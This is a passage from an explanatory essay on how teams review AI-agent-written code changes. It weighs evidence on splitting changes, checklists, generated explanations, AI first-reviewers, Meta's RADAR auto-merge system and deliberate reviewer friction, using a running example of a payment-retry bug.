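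Silent approvals can become a habit in the same way, because a bad approval may go unnoticed for weeks while a slow review annoys a colleague the same day. Reviewers at He's company approved twice as many changes without comment but commented on no more than before. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but if they had read the additional changes as closely as the earlier ones, they would probably have commented on a few more.

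### Refusing changes

Some open-source maintainers now reject changes before reading them. The developer's blog post *the final bottleneck* describes a project called Pi that automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust. Pi also takes "vacations" from outside contributions. The post calls this throttling the inflow, which lowers the number of changes per hour in the load formula.

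Maintainers have reason to be selective. TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time* cites a Linux Foundation report in which people described a quarter of pull requests as low-quality "AI slop". Only 61% of respondents said they review their code in detail before submitting it, and when a contributor doesn't, the maintainer has to.

Most projects with rules about AI allow contributors to use it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found such rules in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these 118, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required a person to be involved and 51% required contributors to disclose that they had used AI.

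A project that stops accepting changes from strangers loses little code but many contributors. The same paper cites older research by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors made up nearly half of all contributors to popular projects but wrote under 2% of the commits. Some long-serving maintainers begin with a single small fix, so a project that no longer accepts those will have fewer experienced reviewers in a few years. Newcomers already seem to be finding it harder to contribute. Afroz and colleagues, also cited there, studied 294 projects and estimated that the share of one-time contributors' changes that were merged was 18% lower than it would have been without AI.

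### Sorting changes before reading them

Owen can't close Ruth's pull request just because he doesn't know her. A company reviewer with too much to read has to choose what to read first and how closely to read it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked 239 practitioners how they make this choice for AI-written changes. They looked for a clear purpose, a limited scope, evidence beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. When these were missing, they were more likely to postpone the change, pass it to someone else, examine it more strictly, or reject it.

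The paper calls this quality reviewability and distinguishes it from correctness. Reviewers can struggle with a correct change if nobody explains why the project needs it, yet easily review an unfinished one whose author says what is missing. Sorting changes by reviewability saves reviewers' time and encourages authors to prepare their work. But reviewability measures how pleasant a change is to review, which may have little to do with how much damage it could cause.

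Ruth's change would look good by most of these standards. It is short, has a clear purpose and includes tests, and Ruth is sitting across the room. Owen might reasonably put it in the pile for a quick look, especially if the next change in the queue has 900 lines and no description. If he sorted by possible harm instead, he would put Ruth's change first because it affects the payment service, even ahead of the 900-line change if that one only rearranged the help pages. He can decide this in seconds from the file names, before he understands any of the code.

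## What shortens a review without lessening understanding?

Moving the payment change to the top of Owen's queue lets him start it sooner, but a careful review may still take him 75 minutes. A useful remedy reduces that active review time without making him less likely to find the misplaced key. Of the studies below, only an experiment on splitting changes measured both. Others measured the whole period from submission to merge, or were surveys of whether developers expected a tool to help.

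### Splitting one change into two

Reviewers often ask authors to submit unrelated edits separately. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this helps. Its 28 participants, 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students, reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files of a small arcade game. Some of the lines added logic to steer one of the enemies, and the others moved code shared by all the enemies into one place. Half of the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received them in two separate pull requests.

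The researchers had planted three faults in the code. Before the review, each participant added three features to the game, so nobody was completely new to it. Participants recorded their screens, which let the researchers subtract breaks and estimate active review time.

| | One pull request | Two pull requests | Could the difference easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median review time, without breaks | 13.9 minutes | 12.7 minutes | Yes |
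| Planted faults found (of 42 possible) | 20 | 17 | Yes |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | No (p = 0.03) |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Splitting the change had no clear effect on how long people took or how many faults they found. People in both groups typically read more than 400 lines an hour and missed over half of the faults. With only 14 people in each group, though, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit or harm.

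The groups also did equally well on four easy questions about what the change was for, such as whether it reorganised some methods. Owen could answer similar questions about Ruth's change ("Does it add retries?") without knowing that a customer can pay twice.

The drop in false alarms is the best argument for splitting, because somebody has to spend time answering each one. But it rests on seven comments in total, and the researchers did not adjust for having run several tests. In the recordings, people with separate pull requests more often opened related files to learn how the changed code fitted in. Di Biase and colleagues think this made their comments more accurate, and it might also explain why splitting saved no time. Owen would also benefit from opening related files.

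An agent's changes can be split this way when they mix purposes. If Ruth's agent had also renamed functions throughout the billing code, she could have told it to put the renames in a separate pull request. But her 66 lines have only one purpose, so there is nothing to separate.

A large feature is harder to split because its parts may not work alone. If four parts depend on one another and each waits six hours for a reviewer, the waits add up to a day. The experiment compared one pull request with two, so it can't show whether splitting a 900-line feature into nine parts would help.

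### Naming the fault to look for

Giving reviewers an instruction is easier than splitting a change. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, telling reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. A checklist applies the same idea to several kinds of fault. The shop's checklist for payment code might include the question "Can the payment company act on a request even if we never get the reply?" If somebody had added that question after an earlier double charge, Owen would know what to investigate even if he had never heard of a lost reply.

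The wording of a checklist question matters a great deal. "Are errors handled?" would not help, because the agent's code does handle errors, and Owen could honestly tick the box. A checklist also covers only faults that somebody has already thought of.

A list of questions also takes time to use. Answering twenty questions at a minute each would take as long as reading the 66 lines carefully. A team could keep a few questions for each part of the codebase, so that someone who edits a help page never sees the question about lost replies. The eightfold result supports a single, well-aimed instruction more strongly than a long list, where reviewers have to divide their attention among twenty questions.

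### An overview before the details

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools, to design a tool for reviewing AI-written changes that cover several files. Seventeen practitioners described what makes such changes hard to review, and seven returned to sketch solutions. Their main concern was trust, because an agent presents every line with the same confidence and a reviewer can't tell which lines deserve the most attention.

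The resulting design has three levels:

1. **The whole change.** Diagrams show which parts of the program the change affects, and a generated walk-through explains the reasoning behind it.
2. **One file at a time.** The tool marks files and lines as riskier if developers have rarely changed them before. A second AI, called the Judge, marks possible problems with red, yellow and green lights.
3. **One chunk at a time.** A chunk is the smallest set of edits that the team can apply together without breaking the program or its tests. The tool links each chunk to the part of the prompt that led to it.

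Chunks help with splitting a large feature because they keep related edits together, even when the edits are in different files. If every edit depends on the others, the whole change is one chunk and can't be split.

Heander and colleagues showed 43 practitioners an animated demonstration of the tool. Of these, 63% expected it to reduce their overall effort, and the same share thought it would help them make better decisions about merging. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three levels averaged 3.50, 3.69 and 3.91, with chunks rated highest. About a third of the respondents had taken part in the earlier workshops, so they may have been inclined to like the result. More importantly, nobody reviewed a change with the tool, and the survey didn't measure active review time or fault detection. The researchers call the results directional rather than conclusive.

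For Ruth's change, the second level could help or mislead. If the code that sends charges has hardly changed in years, the tool would mark the agent's nine edits there as risky, which might lead Owen to the retry routine. But the routine is new, so the tool has no history for it. If the Judge detects an idempotency key and gives the routine a green light, Owen may spend too little time on it, although it is the one part of the change that needs extra attention.

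### Explanations that sound right

A generated walk-through could save Owen the five minutes he needs to work out what the change is for. It might also persuade him that the code is correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also describe anchoring, in which people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before forming their own.

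In an experiment that Rahman and colleagues summarise, Perry and colleagues found a similar gap between confidence and results. Among 47 people doing programming tasks, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. The participants wrote code rather than reviewing it, so the experiment only suggests how an explanation might affect a reviewer.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) includes a review in which an agent posted a summary of a bug fix. The human reviewer replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged it. The fix may well have been right, but because the reviewer couldn't reproduce the bug, they couldn't check that it was gone and could only judge whether the change looked reasonable.

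An explanation would be more useful if it separated what somebody had checked from what the agent merely claimed, as Rahman and colleagues recommend. A reviewer would learn more from two lines such as "Tested: the payment company refuses the card. Not tested: its reply is lost" than from a page of reasoning.

The order of reading might matter as well. Owen needs to know the purpose of the change before he reads the code, but he can leave the AI's verdict until later. If he first listed the ways a charge can fail, he could compare his list with the agent's. This would take a minute or two. The idea that order matters is only an inference from the research on anchoring.

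### Agents as the first reviewers

Many teams now let an AI comment on a change before a person does. GitHub reports in *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* that Copilot has done more than 60 million code reviews and that an agent takes part in over one in five reviews on the site.

Zhong and colleagues studied 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects as the projects adopted such reviewers. They divided each project's history into three periods. In the first, reviews involved no generative AI. In the second, language models commented on code changes. In the third, the projects used agents, which can also look up other files, run tools and check a finding before reporting it.

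The researchers measured speed as the number of days from the opening of a pull request to the final decision, divided by its size in thousands of lines. They grouped the projects by how they had adopted AI reviewers:

| How the projects adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Days per thousand lines before AI | Change once agents took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 | 2.5 fewer |
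| Heavily, from the first language models on | 22% | 5.4 | No clear change |
| Little at first, then rapidly with agents | 32% | 10.4 | 4.5 fewer |

In the first and third groups, decisions came fastest when an agent began the review or several agents took part. In 75% to 95% of those pull requests, an agent posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. These reviews probably took people little active time, although the researchers couldn't measure it. An AI comment doesn't always shorten the conversation. People wrote a median of four comments when they began a review and a language model joined later, compared with two when they reviewed alone.

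Dividing by size makes the speed figures harder to interpret. Ruth's change took 3.25 days from opening to merge, or 49 days per thousand lines. If the agent had added another 66 useless lines and Owen had approved the change at the same moment, the figure would have halved. In the first and third groups, the reviews that involved agents tended to cover larger changes, so size could explain part of their advantage. Size probably doesn't explain all of it, because the share of pull requests that took more than two days also fell.

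To judge quality, Zhong and colleagues looked for six "review smells", which are signs that a review may have gone badly:

- the decision took more than two days;
- the same reviewer handled at least half of the author's pull requests;
- the change had more than 500 lines;
- reviewers asked for changes more than three times;
- the description was empty or had no link to its context;
- nobody except the author, human or AI, took part in the review.

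Before AI reviewers arrived, 81% to 84% of pull requests had at least one smell. With agents, that share rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the rise was statistically significant only in the projects that had used language models heavily from the start. The researchers conclude that faster decisions did not bring better reviews.

But these smells are weak evidence of whether reviewers found faults. Ruth's change has a smell because it took more than two days. If Owen had approved it within a minute, it wouldn't have had that smell, but customers would still have paid twice.

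Most of the rise came from the rule about repeated reviewers, called "Review Buddies". The rule counts AI accounts, so a project that has one agent review everything automatically gives each author a "buddy", even if many people also read the code. If the project rotated three agents so that each reviewed a third of every author's changes, the rule could stop detecting buddies even though no one understood the code any better. The study therefore doesn't show whether agents made fault detection worse.

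The projects also chose when to use agents and on which changes. Reviews started by agents involved routine maintenance more often than reviews by people alone did, and such changes may be easier to approve. Models, teams and workloads also changed between the three periods, and all 207 projects adopted agents, so there is no comparison group without them.

Reading an agent's comments takes time too. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' suggestions. At that rate, Owen would read about six suggestions to find one worth using. That could still be worth his time if the one suggestion concerned the key, but if all six were about variable names, he would have focused on the wrong lines before reaching the loop.

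### Changes that no person reads at Meta

Meta lets some changes join its codebase without human review. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% and changes roughly doubled in length, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review).

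Meta's own coding agent works from stored prompts called runbooks, each written for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. RADAR decides as follows whether one of the agent's changes can skip human review:

1. **Check the runbook's record.** Over the previous 60 days, its changes must have caused no production incidents (failures in the running service). Few may have been reverted or rejected by people, and there must be enough of them to judge by. Meta also limits how many changes a runbook can merge in a day.
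2. **Apply fixed exclusions.** RADAR sends open-source code to a person, along with code that falls under US financial-reporting law and anything that needs an additional review.
3. **Estimate the risk.** A machine-learning model ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. A runbook with a good record can use RADAR for the safest 50% of changes, and others only for the safest 20%.
4. **Have an AI read the code.** It must place every edit in a category that Meta considers safe, such as formatting or added logging, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single sign of risk, such as a suspected bug, disqualifies the change.
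5. **Wait.** The change merges after a set delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer. Meta has an easier route for programs that make the same mechanical edit everywhere, because people approve the program once instead of checking each edit. The route for changes that developers submit themselves is stricter, and by default only the safest 5% can qualify. The author of a qualifying change may merge it at once and have a colleague review it afterwards. Further checks can remove the need for that later review.

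RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Adams and colleagues report that it reduced the median time from publication to closure by "over 330%" compared with human-reviewed changes, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They probably divided the difference by RADAR's time instead of the time for human-reviewed changes. In that case, human-reviewed changes take 4.3 times as long, and the reduction is about 77%. If they meant that human-reviewed changes take 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%. The paper doesn't give the times, so neither reading is certain.

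The paper also reports that the median time changes spend waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Neither figure measures active review time, which is zero for a change that no person reads.

Meta's own researchers found that the changes RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. Experts at the company examined each incident, and a footnote seems to mean they concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

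These comparisons make RADAR look safer than it may be, because it selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. In an example from the paper, the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would send a random half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers and compare the two halves.

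The rates also count all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including those it didn't merge. If the reverts and incidents came only from the 331,720 it merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. That would still be about half the revert rate and one thirty-first of the incident rate for other merged changes. The results are good evidence that Meta can pick out changes that rarely cause incidents, but they don't show that those changes are as safe without human review as they would have been with it.

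RADAR would probably send Ruth's change to Owen, because her request was not a tested runbook and payment code might fall under the financial exclusion. The AI reviewer could be less reliable here. Its safe categories include defensive programming (code that guards against failures), and a retry routine with an idempotency key fits that category at first glance.

Some open-source projects appear to make similar choices informally. Among projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that agents' changes skipped review 69% of the time when they concerned tests, 41% when they reorganised code and 25% when they fixed bugs. For people's changes, the rate ranged only from 8% to 14%. Treating tests as low-risk makes sense if a bad test can't hurt a customer directly, but if Owen skipped Ruth's tests, he would miss what they leave out. Meta is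 more cautious in one respect, since it excludes runbooks from RADAR if their names contain words like "test".

If no person reads a change, the team learns nothing from it. This hardly matters when an agent deletes unused code, but it would matter if Owen's colleagues later had to repair a payment routine that none of them had seen. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off favourable for now, based on a network analysis whose figures they don't report. They warn that this may change as RADAR handles more of the company's code.

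### Slowing reviewers down on purpose

A team could spend the time it saves on low-risk changes on the few that need longer review. Mitchell and colleagues call for "strategic points of friction", steps that make people stop and think before they approve. They argue that people handle routine decisions quickly and automatically, and find it hard to switch to slow, deliberate reasoning in the middle of a task. They also want organisations to rotate the people who supervise agents and teach them to recognise fatigue, but they did not test any of these measures.

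The simplest kind of friction is a minimum review time. A review tool could disable the approve button for 20 minutes, long enough to read Ruth's 66 lines at 200 lines an hour. Programmers in Paulk's study who kept to that pace removed more of the defects, but they had chosen it themselves, and careful people may read more slowly. A minimum time also wouldn't ensure that Owen reads the code, because he could answer his email while he waits.

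A comprehension question is harder to get past without thinking. Before approving, Owen might have to name one failure that the tests don't cover. He would need to look at the test file, and the question wouldn't reveal the fault as one about lost replies would. But he could paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer. Heander and colleagues discarded 54 of the 97 responses to their survey because those 54 appeared to come from a language model. Strangers filling in an online survey have less at stake than a colleague approving payment code, but a written answer is no longer good evidence that a person thought about the question.

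A second reviewer might catch faults the first one misses. In the experiment on splitting changes, participants found 44% of the planted faults. If two such reviewers worked independently and every fault were equally hard to find, together they would find 69%, but they would spend about twice as much active time reviewing. In practice, people tend to miss the same difficult faults. Two reviewers who have never heard of a lost reply will probably both approve Ruth's change, so the shop would gain more from one reviewer who knows the payment company's system than from two who don't.

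A second reviewer can also make the first one less careful, since each may assume the other is checking. A team that requires two approvals could avoid this by giving each reviewer a different job. For example, Owen could trace the failures while his colleague checks for other software that already retries payments.

The main objection to all of this is that people learn to click through, as they can with an agent's repeated permission requests. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue". If every change came with a question, Owen would soon be giving the same answer every time.

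Friction is therefore more likely to work if it is rare. Suppose the shop receives 100 changes a week and five of them affect payments. Spending ten extra minutes on every change would take reviewers nearly 17 hours, while spending them only on the five would take 50 minutes and still feel unusual. Meta already uses its risk score to recommend reviewers for high-risk changes, and a team could use a similar score to decide when to ask reviewers a question. To find out whether reviewers still clicked through, the shop could occasionally submit a change with a known fault, block it from merging, and see who approved it.

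### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Effect on time | Effect on fault detection or understanding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting unrelated edits | No clear effect on active review time | No clear effect on faults found or understanding; fewer false alarms | Moderate: one controlled experiment, but only 28 people |
| Naming the kind of fault to look for | Uncertain; a long checklist adds time | Vulnerabilities about eight times as likely to be found | Good for one security instruction, indirect for checklists |
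| Three-level view of a change | 63% of respondents expected less effort | Not measured | Weak: opinions of a demonstration |
| Generated explanations | Could save time on working out the purpose | Fluent text can make wrong answers more convincing | Indirect: mostly from tasks other than code review |
| Agents as first reviewers | Faster decisions in two of three groups of projects; active review time not measured | Process smells did not improve; faults not measured | Large study, but observational |
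| No human review for low-risk changes | No active review time; time to close probably 70% to 77% shorter | Fewer reverts and incidents, partly because of selection; no person learns the code | Large, but measured by Meta without a matched comparison |
| Minimum review time | Longer by design | Slower readers removed more defects, but chose their own pace | Indirect |
| Comprehension questions | Longer by design | Could expose gaps, unless people hand the question to an AI | Weak: argument rather than measurement |
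| Required second reviewer | About twice the active review time | At best, 69% of faults found instead of 44% | Weak: a calculation that assumes independent reviewers |
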